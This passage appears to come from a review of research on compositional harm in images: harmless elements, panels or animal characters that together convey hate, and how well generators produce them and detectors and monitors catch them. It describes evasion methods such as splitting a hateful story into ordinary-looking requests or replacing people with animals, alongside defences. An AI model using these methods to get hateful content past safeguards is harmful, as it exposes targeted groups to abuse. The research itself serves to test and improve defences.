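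MuPHI has the same design, with one picture and two captions, so it may have the same weakness. The language model that wrote its harmless captions was told to write short positive phrases and to condemn any dangerous activity in the picture. A detector trained on MuPHI could learn to recognise that upbeat tone without using the picture. This would help to explain why the Qwen model scored 91.6 on MuPHI and much lower on real memes. It is less of a concern for the scores of models that were not trained on MuPHI.

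To block both shortcuts, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues crossed two scenes with two requests. Their example is a photograph of food:

| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Harmless | Harmless |
| Spoiled food | Harmless | Harmful |

A detector given only the picture can't distinguish the two requests about spoiled food, and one given only the request can't distinguish the two dishes. So neither can rank the harmful combination first in more than half of such groups, except by luck.

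The researchers built 600 such groups and held some back for testing. In the held-back groups, probes on two open models ranked the harmful combination first 95.8% and 93.0% of the time, so the information needed to recognise these combinations was present inside the models. However, a probe did almost as well on the first model (93.0%) when it received internal activity from separate runs on the picture and the request. On the second model it reached 85.9%.

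A probe can do well on the four-way test by adding one score for a hazardous scene to another for a request to act, since the harmful combination has the highest total. Serving spoiled food, for example, is harmful because the food is hazardous and the request is to do something with it. Memes are often harder. A caption about a dishwasher is harmless on a picture of a truck and sexist on a picture of a woman, but neither a dishwasher nor a woman is a hazard that can be scored separately. Detecting the harm requires working out what the caption implies about the picture. A high score on the four-way test is therefore only weak evidence that a model could interpret such a meme.

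Palaskar and colleagues agree with Zhang, Qiu and colleagues that high scores on earlier safety tests are poor evidence that a model understands a picture and its text together. The two groups seem to disagree about what the models lack. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reason about combinations, while the probes show that the models contain much of the necessary information.

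Both could be right, because a probe doesn't measure a model's output. By the layer just before the models begin to answer, the probes' success had fallen from 95.8% to 83.1% on one model and from 93.0% to 55.6% on the other. Information that a probe can easily read halfway through a model may therefore be harder for the model to use when it produces a verdict. That would fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that a model can name a danger without acting on it, though the studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

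The probes detect harm poorly outside their training data. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained a probe on one public test set and applied it to another, AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.67. Choosing a new threshold could correct the false-positive rate but not the probes' poor ranking of the items, so at a false-positive rate of about 5% they caught only 6% to 14% of the harmful ones.

Reusing photographs can hide this weakness. When one of the public sets was split by the wording of the request, 58.5% of the test items shared a photograph with the training data. One probe had a recall of 88.0% on that split and 29.9% when all the test photographs were new. A service that checks freshly generated pictures will also be working with images the probe has not seen, and harmful requests will be much rarer there than in any of these tests.

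## Tests with harmless objects or scenes that add up to a harmful message

Researchers have also studied compositional harm in single pictures without words and in series of pictures. They test generators as well as detectors, because a generator can cause this harm only if it can draw the combination.

### Pairs of harmless concepts

Zhang and colleagues, whose formula defines this kind of harm, built a test called TwoHamsters to measure how often generators produce it. The name refers to hamsters being solitary animals that fight when they have to share a cage. The researchers had a language model pose as people of different ages, faiths, races and occupations and suggest risky pairs, of which experts kept 51. The largest groups concern hate speech (14) and violence (12). The others cover drugs and gambling, public crises, sexual content and harassment.

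The test has about 20,000 prompts. Of these, 5,851 ask for both concepts of a harmful pair, and most of the rest ask for one concept alone. Zhang and colleagues ran ten text-only generators on the main set. They ran three more, which can also merge or edit pictures, on smaller sets of 510 requests. They then calculated several rates, of which three matter most here:

alignment rate = images that show both concepts / requests for a harmful pair

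defence rate = 1 − (unsafe images that show both concepts / requests for a harmful pair)

conditional defence rate = 1 − (unsafe images that show both concepts / images that show both concepts)

| Generator | Alignment rate | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
| SDXL | 76.78% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
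| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| GPT Image 2 (text requests only) | 87.75% | 15.95% | 4.22% |

The early Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a far higher defence rate than the newer FLUX.1, but it drew both concepts less than half the time. About 51 of its 58.5 points come from pictures that lacked at least one concept, and only about 7 come from pictures that showed both and were still judged safe.

Even those 7 points may not reflect safety. The prompts specify how the two concepts should interact, and a weak generator may draw both objects but not the interaction.

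FLUX.1's figures partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts. They generated a picture for each candidate prompt with FLUX.1 and discarded about 60,000 prompts, mostly because the picture didn't match the requested concepts well enough. Annotators then removed prompts whose FLUX.1 picture didn't show the intended harm. This selection almost guaranteed that FLUX.1 would have a very high alignment rate and a very low defence rate. The trend from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.5 is better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues used neither model to select prompts.

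### Doubtful pairs and a doubtful judge

Some of the 51 pairs can also appear in harmless pictures. Zhang and colleagues label a child and an arcade as underage gambling, which fits a child at a slot machine but not a child playing pinball. Someone with a wine bottle in the car may just be bringing it home from the shop. Other pairs, such as garbage and a city, could illustrate an ordinary news story. The three experts who checked the pictures agreed fairly well (a Gwet's AC1 of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they knew which harm each pair was supposed to show.

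The test also has no harmless prompts that use the same pairs of concepts as the harmful ones. It includes 500 harmless prompts with several concepts, but a generator that always refused to draw a child in an arcade would still get full credit for safety.

This gap may also affect the automatic judge that produced the scores. Zhang and colleagues trained it on their own dataset, where the concepts are harmless alone and harmful together. It could have learned to call a picture unsafe whenever both concepts appear, which would push every conditional defence rate toward zero. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on TwoHamsters pictures (0.83) but only moderately on combinations from another dataset (0.49). The low conditional rates in the table are therefore decent evidence that generators draw these pairs on request, but weaker evidence that the pictures are harmful.

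The results for individual pairs are also hard to interpret as differences in safety. Flames at Notre-Dame had one of the lowest average defence rates and flames at a school had one of the highest, although a school fire is about as disturbing. Photographs of the 2019 cathedral fire are common, so generators may be better at drawing it.

### Filters, retrained detectors and erased concepts

Zhang and colleagues tested eight safety filters on a mix of harmful FLUX.1 pictures and harmless ones. They report recall, precision and accuracy, from which one can calculate the false-positive rates in this table.

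| Filter | What it checks | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1% | about 35% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.9% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.9% | about 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.7% | about 1% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.5% | about 1% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92.1% | about 35% |

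The combined filter wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless items, too many for any service to use it to block pictures automatically. Its F1 of 94.4 barely reflects these false alarms because harmful pictures outnumbered harmless ones by more than ten to one.

Image filters rarely flag harmless pictures, but they miss about half or more of the harmful ones. Combinations of harmless elements explain only some of these misses. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested moderation tools on pictures from openly harmful prompts and also found high precision and low recall. The tools did especially poorly on stereotypes and hate speech.

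Training a detector on examples of harmful pairs helps it catch them, though less so when the pairs are new to it. Zhang and colleagues retrained two of the filters and tested each on new pictures of familiar pairs and on pairs held back from training. MultiHeaded's recall rose from 21.5% to 90.6% on familiar pairs but reached only 68.3% on new ones. PerspectiveVision's rose from 24.7% to 84.9% on familiar pairs and reached 69.9% on new ones. Some of what the filters learned therefore carried over to new pairs, but MultiHeaded also raised many false alarms. Its F1 on new pairs was 57.7, which implies that about half of the pictures it flagged were harmless.

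Concept erasure instead changes the generator so that it stops drawing a particular concept. Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods of suppressing concepts, including two that only add instructions to the prompt, on SDXL and ten of the pairs. The highest defence rate any method reached was 44.6%, up from 22.8%. With that method, SDXL drew the erased pairs together 20 percentage points less often, but it also drew unrelated pairs 17 points less often. Somebody also has to name a pair before it can be erased, and Zhang and colleagues tested only pairs they had named, so there is little reason to expect erasure to help with new ones.

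Newer methods target the relation between concepts. *From Concepts to Interactions* (2026) suppresses unsafe interactions and tries to leave the concepts intact. On FLUX, it substantially reduced unsafe interactions, and the generator still drew harmless ones almost as accurately as before. However, its main tests cover nudity, violence and blood, which a viewer can recognize without much inference. *TIDIER* (2026) proposes a database that links harmful combinations to benign counterparts, so that the system can draw something harmless instead. People would review new entries, which could help with recent memes but would take time.

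### Stories over several pictures

Leng and colleagues took the stories for their test of generators from 4chan's /pol/ board, a forum known for racist posts. Two annotators went through 4,151 posts and agreed on 64 that told a hateful or similarly harmful story. The researchers excluded nine that sexualized children. The remaining 55 include 22 stories that target Black people, 12 that target East Asians, nine that target Jewish people, and five dark versions of children's stories.

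They rewrote each story as two to five requests for ordinary-looking scenes. Each story had versions in English and Chinese and in three styles: photographs, comics like *Tintin* and cartoons like *Tom and Jerry*. They ran every version three times on five generators, 4,950 runs in all, and retried each refused request once. The generators completed 4,717 stories, and annotators judged whether each one was hateful.

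| Generator | Hateful, all completed stories | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 80.4% | 96.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 82.9% | 99.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

The two older models look safer only in Chinese. Leng and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that these models often garbled Chinese writing. If a story makes its point in a speech bubble and the bubble contains meaningless strokes, the point is lost and the annotators call the story safe, much as poor drawing made Stable Diffusion 1.4 look safe. The researchers don't say how many of the "safe" stories had this problem, but the explanation is convincing because the rates for the same stories in English are near-perfect. Refusals can't explain the difference, because the percentages cover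 only completed stories.

The garbled bubbles also show that many of these stories depend on words inside the pictures, and some of those words may be suspicious on their own. Leng and colleagues designed each panel to look ordinary, but they don't report asking people to judge the panels separately, as Wang and colleagues did with video components. A detector might therefore catch some of the stories from a single panel.

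Neither the main text nor the appendix gives results by style, but the averages limit how much style can have mattered for the best generators. GPT Image 2 completed roughly equal numbers of stories in each of three styles and averaged 99%, so none of the styles can have been far below 97%. Style could have made a much larger difference to the detectors, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

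Leng and colleagues also called the generators through their developer APIs. A consumer app may add a chat model that can decline a request, so these rates may be higher than an ordinary user would get.

### Whether better generators are less safe

Zhang and colleagues conclude that following instructions conflicts with safety, because a generator that draws exactly what users ask for also draws harmful combinations more reliably. The story results fit this conclusion, since the newer generators completed more hateful stories than the older ones.

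I think better drawing makes a generator less safe when nothing checks whether harmless elements combine into a harmful message. Many open generators have no way to refuse. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, tested open models that both interpret and generate images, and found that they refused none of the unsafe requests for new pictures. If such a model gets better at drawing, its harmful pictures will also become more accurate.

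Safeguards can greatly reduce harmful output when the harm is visible in the request. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and asked several generators to produce them. For plain text requests, GPT-5 produced harmful pictures 26.4% of the time and the open model Qwen-Image 73.1%. GPT-5 is at least as capable as Qwen-Image, so its lower rate probably comes from its safeguards.

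Lee and colleagues also report that generators with better scores for following prompts tend to be riskier, with a correlation of 0.53 across four models. This holds only for plain text requests. The correlation is −0.28 when calculated from the average unsafe rates they list for the same models across all image tasks. With only four models, neither figure is good evidence of a general rule.

Splitting up a request has opposite effects in the two studies. When Lee and colleagues requested the same harmful pictures in other ways, GPT-5's unsafe rate rose to 34.8% for merging two harmless pictures and 31.3% for editing a picture step by step. In Zhang and colleagues' test, merging pictures made GPT Image 2 safer, with a conditional defence rate of 22.8% compared with 4.2% for text.

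The likely reason is that Lee and colleagues' text requests describe something recognizably harmful, which a filter could block if the requests were not split up. Zhang and colleagues' requests are meant to seem harmless from the start, so splitting them up gains little and may just make the picture harder to draw.

### What existing detectors miss in stories

To test detectors, Leng and colleagues selected 969 hateful sets of pictures from the three newer generators and made 990 harmless sets from benign counterparts. The best existing detector was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model. Given all the panels together, it caught 67.5% of the hateful sets and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 48.9%.

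Models built specifically for safety did much worse. OpenAI's moderation service caught 7.3% of the hateful sets, Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4%, and LlavaGuard caught none, although a version of LlavaGuard had caught almost half of the harmful pairs in TwoHamsters.

The 969 sets are versions of only 55 stories, so they provide less evidence than 969 independent sets would. If the sets were independent, the margin of error on Gemini's recall would be about 3 percentage points. If Gemini always gave the same verdict on every version of a story, the margin would be about 12 points. The actual margin is probably between the two, which is small enough to leave no doubt that Llama Guard 4 fails on these stories.

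### Judging the whole conversation

Leng and colleagues also built a monitor that sits between the user and the generator. It is meant for providers, because they have the session history. Before each new picture, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads all the prompts from the session in order and judges whether together they express hateful intent. If it judges that they do, the service refuses the new request and ends the session.

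The monitor caught 107 of 110 hateful stories (97.3%) and stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones (1.82%). In a second test, the user uploaded the first picture, so part of the story was not in words, and the monitor judged the picture together with the prompts. It caught 92.6% of the hateful stories and stopped none of the 990 harmless ones.

The same model caught only about two thirds of the stories when it judged the finished pictures. Prompts are easier to judge because they state who the characters are and what they say, while a detector that receives only pictures has to infer this. However, a monitor that reads only prompts can't check the finished picture or a caption added later.

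Small edits are hard to interpret without knowing what the user wanted, and Peng and colleagues found further evidence that this context helps. They compared an automatic judge with human experts on 229 edited pictures. The two agreed 93.0% of the time when the judgment took the user's intent into account, but only 79.9% when it was based on the picture alone.

The monitor's false-positive rate is uncertain, because two false alarms in 110 stories are compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 6%. The monitor also makes a new judgment at every turn, and no story had more than five turns. Making a 40-page picture book would take many more turns, each with another chance of a false alarm.

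Even at the measured false-alarm rate, if one session in a thousand were hateful, the monitor would stop about 19 harmless sessions for every hateful one. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, since most sessions look less like hate than the benign counterparts do. A provider could also have a stronger model review each flagged session before ending it.

### Describing the story before judging it

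A platform that receives only the finished pictures can ask a model to describe the story first and then judge the description. To describe the story, the model has to state how the panels relate, a step it can skip when it judges the pictures directly. Leng and colleagues tried this with the panels as separate pictures and with the panels stacked in one tall picture. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to explain each story and then classify it.

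| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct verdict, stacked | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, description first, stacked | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct verdict, separate | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, description first, separate | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training, separate | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training, separate | 78.9% | 5.9% |

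Telling the model to describe first raised recall without adding false alarms, so the model wasn't just flagging more of everything. This also needs no training, which makes it the easier remedy to adopt. But Flash-Lite is a small model, and similar instructions in the caption tests helped weaker models much more than stronger ones.

The trained model's results need more caution because it could have scored well by recognizing plots. Its training pictures came from 30 of the 55 stories, and the test included new pictures of those stories. On the other 25 stories, its recall was 76.7% and its false-positive rate was 7.1%. This implies a recall of about 81% on the 30 stories it trained on, so recognizing plots helped only a little.

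That is a much smaller drop than Zhang and colleagues found for new pairs. But all 55 stories came from one forum over two weeks, and the same team rewrote them and created the harmless versions. The model may do worse on propaganda from another country or about another group.

### Sets of pictures in any order

In Leng and colleagues' stories, the order of the panels usually matters. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* covers a broader problem, where clues are spread across several pictures and often mean the same in any order. Tablets, a digital scale and small plastic bags suggest drug dealing whichever comes first. Researchers at Tsinghua University collected 1,434 harmful sets of this kind, most of them AI-generated, and an equal number of harmless sets. They used this collection to train a detector called MiShield, which identifies the important objects, describes how they are related and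 then gives a verdict.

They kept 574 sets for testing, half of them harmful. Each false-positive rate below is 100% minus the share of harmless sets that the model classified correctly.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall when merged into one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiShield-8B | 92.0% | 9.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% | 71.4% |
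| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 0.7% | 9.4% |

MiShield had the best overall accuracy, at 91.1% compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.4. Its lead shrank to two points (86.7% against 84.7%) on kinds of harm left out of its training. Training on sets of pictures therefore helps a small model catch up with much larger ones, but much of MiShield's advantage depends on having seen the same kinds of harm in training.

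The large models flagged far more harmless sets here than the small ones did in Leng and colleagues' test. Both the models and the material differ, so it is hard to tell why. Llama Guard 4 failed on both tests, which makes it a poor choice for detecting this kind of harm.

Merging the pictures sharply lowered recall for most of the stronger models, but stacking the panels made almost no difference to Flash-Lite on Leng and colleagues' stories. A platform whose detector accepts only one picture at a time should measure how much merging lowers recall on its own material.

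MiShield still flags some harmless content and misses some harmful content. It mistook a crate of green cast objects packed in straw for a hidden landmine, and it interpreted a set of pictures showing drug packaging as somebody bagging sweets. GPT-5.4 also raised a false alarm when it interpreted a hobbyist's tickets, cash and handwritten records as an illegal deal. A detector that looks for connections between pictures will sometimes find one that isn't there, but making it more reluctant to connect them would cause it to miss more harmful sets like the drug packaging one.

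## Tests with cartoon animals and drawn styles

The caption and story tests can't show whether an innocent look makes harm harder to detect. Leng and colleagues generated their stories as photographs, comics and cartoons, but published no detection results by style. A direct test would compare detectors' results on versions of one hateful scene that differ only in appearance. Chu and colleagues came closest to this in *AnimalFarm* by replacing the people in hateful scenes with animals.

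### Drawing the scenes with animals

Chu and colleagues collected 792 images from 4chan's /pol/ board in the first half of March 2026. They kept the 35 that two reviewers independently considered hateful because of the scene, not mainly because of written words. They wrote a description of each scene and asked generators to draw it with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a toothy collectible doll with a roughly human body. Cats and rabbits usually have pleasant associations, while foxes and pigs often stand for cunning, greed or dirt.

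In an editing task, generators received 30 hateful images of people from Wikimedia Commons, with instructions to replace the people with one of the characters. A conversation task used the same images and added another request to change the characters' poses but keep the hateful elements. Each request was run three times, and annotators labelled every picture.

| Task | Scheduled requests | Produced a picture | Pictures labelled hateful | Requests that gave a hateful picture | Same, GPT Image 2 only |
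|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 8,400 | 94.7% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 66.6% |
| Editing | 3,150 | 92.2% | 89.1% | 82.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversation | 2,700 | 83.9% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 75.3% |
| All | 14,250 | 92.1% | 95.9% | 88.3% | about 70% |

The first task covered eight generators, the second seven and the third three, so the rows aren't directly comparable. When given text descriptions, the seven generators other than GPT Image 2 produced hateful pictures for at least 94% of requests.

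Every picture that GPT Image 2 drew from a text description was hateful, so its lower rate comes entirely from requests that produced no picture. Many of these were probably refusals, but Chu and colleagues didn't separate refusals from other failures. GPT Image 2 produced a picture for 77.3% of the Chinese requests and 55.8% of the English ones. It also drew pigs less often (54.3%) than the other characters (67.1% to 73.8%). If refusals explain these gaps, its safeguards depend on the language and the animal even when the scene is the same.

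Chu and colleagues don't report how often the same generators draw the same scenes with people instead of animals, so the high overall rates don't show that animals help a hateful request get past a generator's safeguards.

The choice of animal also affected the annotators' labels. In the editing task, they called 93.4% of the pig pictures hateful, compared with 82.8% of the cat pictures. The generators may have lost more of the stereotype when they drew cats, or the same stereotype may look less like a comment on people when it is applied to a cat. An innocent character can therefore sometimes reduce the harm as well as hide it.

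### How many of the pictures detectors caught

Chu and colleagues selected 4,370 of the hateful pictures to test detectors. They first tried seven detectors on the 30 human originals. Two commercial moderation services, from OpenAI and Amazon, caught none of the 30, so the main test covered the other five. The table shows the five detectors' recall on the originals, on the animal versions edited from them, and on the whole set.

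| Detector | Human originals | Edited to show animals | All 4,370 animal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

Recall was between 14 and 35 points lower on the edited versions than on the originals. Chu and colleagues warn against comparing recall between their sets of images, and comparing the first column with the last would mix up the effects of the animals and of the different scenes. But the first two columns use the same 30 scenes, so the drop is decent evidence that something about the animal versions made them harder to detect.

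The animals may not be the only reason recall fell. An editing model redraws much of the picture, and hostile details can disappear even if annotators still consider the result hateful. The originals also come from a public archive, so a detector may have been trained on some of them alongside text describing them as racist. A useful control would have the same generators replace the people with other people from the same group. If recall fell just as far, the editing would explain the drop.

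The weaker detectors' results depended more on the character. Q16 caught 66.0% of the pig pictures but 40.0% of the cat pictures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 52.2% and 34.3%. GPT-5.5 varied less, from 69.3% on foxes to 78.1% on Labubu. Claude and LlavaGuard did almost as badly on foxes as on cats, even though foxes, like pigs, have a bad reputation, so the results don't clearly show that pleasant animals hide hate better than unpleasant ones.

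### Matched pairs of people and cats

To find out why detectors miss these pictures, Chu and colleagues examined pairs that showed the same scene, once with a person and once with an animal. In one pair, based on an anti-Asian caricature, Q16's hate score was 0.734 for the human version and 0.342 for the cat version. When they mapped which areas of each picture contributed to the score, the area around the mouth and chin contributed clearly in the human version and much less in the cat version.

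One test of LlavaGuard divided each picture into 64 squares, covered one square at a time with gray and measured how the hate score changed. In a racist caricature with exaggerated lips, covering parts of the face lowered the score, so those parts had counted as evidence of hate. In the cat version, which kept the lips, covering parts of the face mostly raised the score or changed it little. LlavaGuard gave the human version a 0.881 probability of being hateful and the cat version 0.377.

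These maps suggest that both detectors learned to recognise racist caricature mainly in human faces. However, Chu and colleagues chose the Q16 pairs because Q16 had caught the human version and missed the animal one, so its score had to fall in every pair. Such pairs can't show how often changing the face causes a miss, and they say that other errors may have other causes. A stronger test would change only the face and measure all the pairs, including those where the detector caught both versions.

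The stereotype remains when a cat replaces the person. Q16 is built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words. When Chu and colleagues gave CLIP a hateful cat picture and the word "watermelon", which refers to a racist stereotype about Black people, it responded to the right part of the picture. Its responses to "thick lips" and "cute animal" fell on neighbouring parts of the same face, which may cause errors in a classifier that relies on CLIP.

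### Turning the animals back into people

Chu and colleagues' most interesting remedy is depiction reversal, which removes the animals before a model judges the scene. A hypothetical cartoon, for example, draws on the old slur that Irish immigrants are drunkards. Cats in green hats lie among empty bottles on a pier, and a well-dressed cat sweeps them into the sea beneath a sign that reads "Keep our town clean".

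1. A vision-language model describes the layout, actions, clothing, props, background and text. It concentrates on the scene and not on the species.
2. A language model rewrites the description so that every character is a person and everything else stays the same. A well-dressed man now sweeps men in green hats off the pier.
3. A language model reads the new description, without the picture, and decides whether the scene is hateful.

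Gemini 3.1 Flash performed all three tasks. The table compares this method with others on 3,495 hateful pictures and 3,650 harmless ones. Chu and colleagues report the false-positive rate only for depiction reversal. The other false-positive rates were calculated from recall and F1.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct verdict | 76.1% | below 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, direct verdict | 66.9% | below 0.5% |
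| Gemini 3.1 Flash, told to imagine people instead | 81.4% | below 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, description without rewriting | 69.2% | about 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, depiction reversal | 92.7% | 0.082% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after special training | 97.2% | about 1% |

Describing the picture raised recall by only about two points and produced many more false alarms, for reasons Chu and colleagues don't explain. Rewriting the animals as people then raised recall by another 23.5 points and removed nearly all the false alarms.

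This is better evidence that the animals cause misses than the matched pairs are. The comparison used the same descriptions and judging model with and without the rewriting, and it covered thousands of pictures that nobody had selected for their scores. However, a model that rewrites a scene may also spell out a hostile meaning that the first description only implied. Rewriting the cats as dogs would show how much of the gain comes from this.

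Gemini achieved part of the same gain in a single step when told to imagine people in place of the animals. GPT-5.5 improved only from 76.1% to 79.3% with the same instructions. The instructions also listed ways a picture can be hateful, so some of the improvement may come from the list.

Depiction reversal still missed 255 hateful pictures. In some cases the first description left out a small prop or background text, and in others the rewriting lost the hateful meaning. For example, if the description of the pier left out the green hats, the judging model would read about a man sweeping drunks into the sea, which is cruel but targets no ethnic group.

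### A detector trained on animal pictures

The specially trained detector performs the same three steps inside one small model, so it takes less compute to run. Chu and colleagues trained it on 698 hateful pictures from 13 scenes and 640 harmless ones from 20 scenes. They first trained it to imitate written reasoning that describes the picture, replaces the animals and judges the result. They then rewarded its own attempts, with 70% of the reward for a correct verdict and the rest for following the format, covering a checklist and naming the targeted group. Recall was 85.3% after the first stage and 97.2% after the second.

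The detector can probably handle a character it wasn't trained on. It caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu pictures in the test, the same share as for foxes, even though the training pictures included no Labubu. No version of a test scene appeared in training, so the detector couldn't succeed by remembering scenes.

It is less clear that the detector can handle material from elsewhere. The harmless training pictures were all generated from text descriptions of everyday scenes, while many of the hateful ones were edits of archive images. The detector may therefore have learned to treat the look of an edited archive image as a sign of hate. Chu and colleagues didn't test it on another team's collection. Saha and colleagues' detector did much worse in that kind of test.

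### What the annotators had already seen

All the recall figures treat the annotators' labels as correct, but the annotators saw the human versions of the scenes before they labelled the animal ones. Although they had to find recognisable signs of hate in the generated picture itself, a stereotype is easier to notice after seeing it in plain form. Someone who came across the cat picture on social media might notice nothing, and some of the pictures that detectors missed may seem harmless to most people too.

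The agreement between annotators doesn't resolve this, because all of them had seen the human versions. The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the pictures, but nearly all the pictures were hateful, so two people who randomly labelled 95% of them hateful would agree about 91% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.562. Most disagreements were about vague signs, such as a choice of colour or an animal's clothes.

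Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the labels. If a policy assumes a reader who knows the code and the context, the labels need to come from informed people. Estimating how a picture affects an ordinary audience would require labels from people who hadn't seen the human version.

### Harmless pictures and satire

Depiction reversal wrongly flagged only 3 of the 3,650 harmless pictures, but the pictures in this set were easy to recognise as harmless. Most came from 80 positive or neutral everyday scenes that a language model had written, and the rest came from a web search. None was a benign counterpart to a harmful picture. A benign counterpart to the pier cartoon, for example, might show the same cats in green hats celebrating St Patrick's Day while a street cleaner sweeps up the bottles.

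Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, edited real unsafe photographs to change only the unsafe feature, which gave 1,510 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. They tested general-purpose models on these pairs and gave each model a written policy with all the information it needed to decide. No model exceeded 76% accuracy. GPT-4o was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% on less closely matched pictures. Its recall and precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe pictures in the pairs and about 10% of the other safe pictures.

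GPT-4o's false-positive rate was therefore high even without close counterparts, and close matching raised it only slightly. The most common mistake across models was to call both pictures in a pair safe. These results can't be used to predict how well depiction reversal would do, because the model, policies and pictures were all different, but they do suggest that the 0.082% figure came from easy material.

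Satire is likely to be even harder. Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, a comic about the Holocaust, draws Jews as mice and Nazis as cats. Depiction reversal would turn a panel from it into a description of soldiers terrorising Jewish prisoners. The judging model would then have to recognise that the work condemns what it shows, without the drawing, the rest of the book or the animal metaphor that helps readers see the author's purpose. The same problem affects a cartoon that repeats a stereotype to mock the people who believe it.

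Some cartoon animals don't stand for people. Replacing a dog on a lead with a person would turn an ordinary picture into a degrading one. Depiction reversal should therefore probably apply only when the animals wear clothes, talk or otherwise behave like people, and it needs testing on pictures where it is unclear whether they do.

A very low overall false-positive rate could hide a high rate among satirists and history teachers, because their pictures make up a tiny share of what a service handles. Before using the method to block pictures, a provider should measure the rate separately for satire, historical material and close counterparts.

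### Drawn styles without animals

Replacing people with animals changes a picture's subject as well as its look. A test of whether a drawn style alone lowers detection has to keep the subject the same.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that style might matter. It compared eight detectors on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures. All five detectors that covered hateful content did worse at detecting it in the generated pictures. Q16's F1 was 0.641 for real pictures and 0.336 for generated ones, and that of GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, fell from 0.556 to 0.254. Across all kinds of harm, however, three of the eight detectors did better on generated pictures, including one trained only on them.

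These scores come from different pictures on different websites, so the subjects and the share of harmful pictures may have differed as well as the style. Qu and colleagues noticed that detectors often missed generated pictures that looked like art or combined several small images in a grid. They tested this by giving violent and sexual photographs an oil-painting look at six strengths and arranging them in grids of three sizes. After they discarded photographs whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained.

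The three detectors tested, all trained only on real pictures, generally made more mistakes as the painting effect became stronger or the grid larger. But the originals were all photographs that the detectors had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. The matched pairs of people and cats have the same weakness. A random change of the same size, such as a different crop, might also have caused some errors. The test is small and includes no hateful pictures.

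A newer test, by contrast, found that style had little effect, though it measured whether models give harmful help, not whether they detect harm. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 75 scenes in their original form and as pixel art, pencil sketches, oil paintings and film noir. The average rate of harmful help stayed between 57.0% and 61.7%, and no style was consistently worse.

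There is good evidence that animal characters make hateful pictures harder to detect, but only weak evidence that a drawn style does so by itself. Older detectors trained on photographs are the most likely to have trouble with drawings. To test whether style alone affects recent vision-language models, researchers would need to show them the same hateful scene, with the same people in it, as a photograph and as a cartoon.

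Researchers would also have to check that the cartoon is still harmful. Qu and colleagues say in a footnote that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form, and they judged their pictures by content regardless of form. This seems reasonable for racist stereotypes but less so for gore, since a pixel-art wound is much less disturbing than a photographed one. A detector may therefore sometimes be right to treat the drawing more leniently.

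### Symbols hidden in ordinary scenes

A picture of an ordinary scene can also hide a word or symbol. In a well-known harmless example, a generated picture shows a crowd on a city street at night, and their clothes form the word "OBEY" when seen from a distance. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,571 pictures that hide slurs or hateful symbols in a similar way.

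Detectors missed most of the hidden slurs and symbols. The best of six classifiers, Q16, caught 20.9% of the slurs and 24.5% of the symbols, and the best of nine vision-language models caught 10.2% and 9.0%. When Qu and colleagues showed the same slurs and symbols openly, Q16 caught 84.6% of the symbols and GPT-4o caught all the slurs and symbols. Since the hateful content was the same in both conditions, the surrounding scene almost certainly caused the misses.

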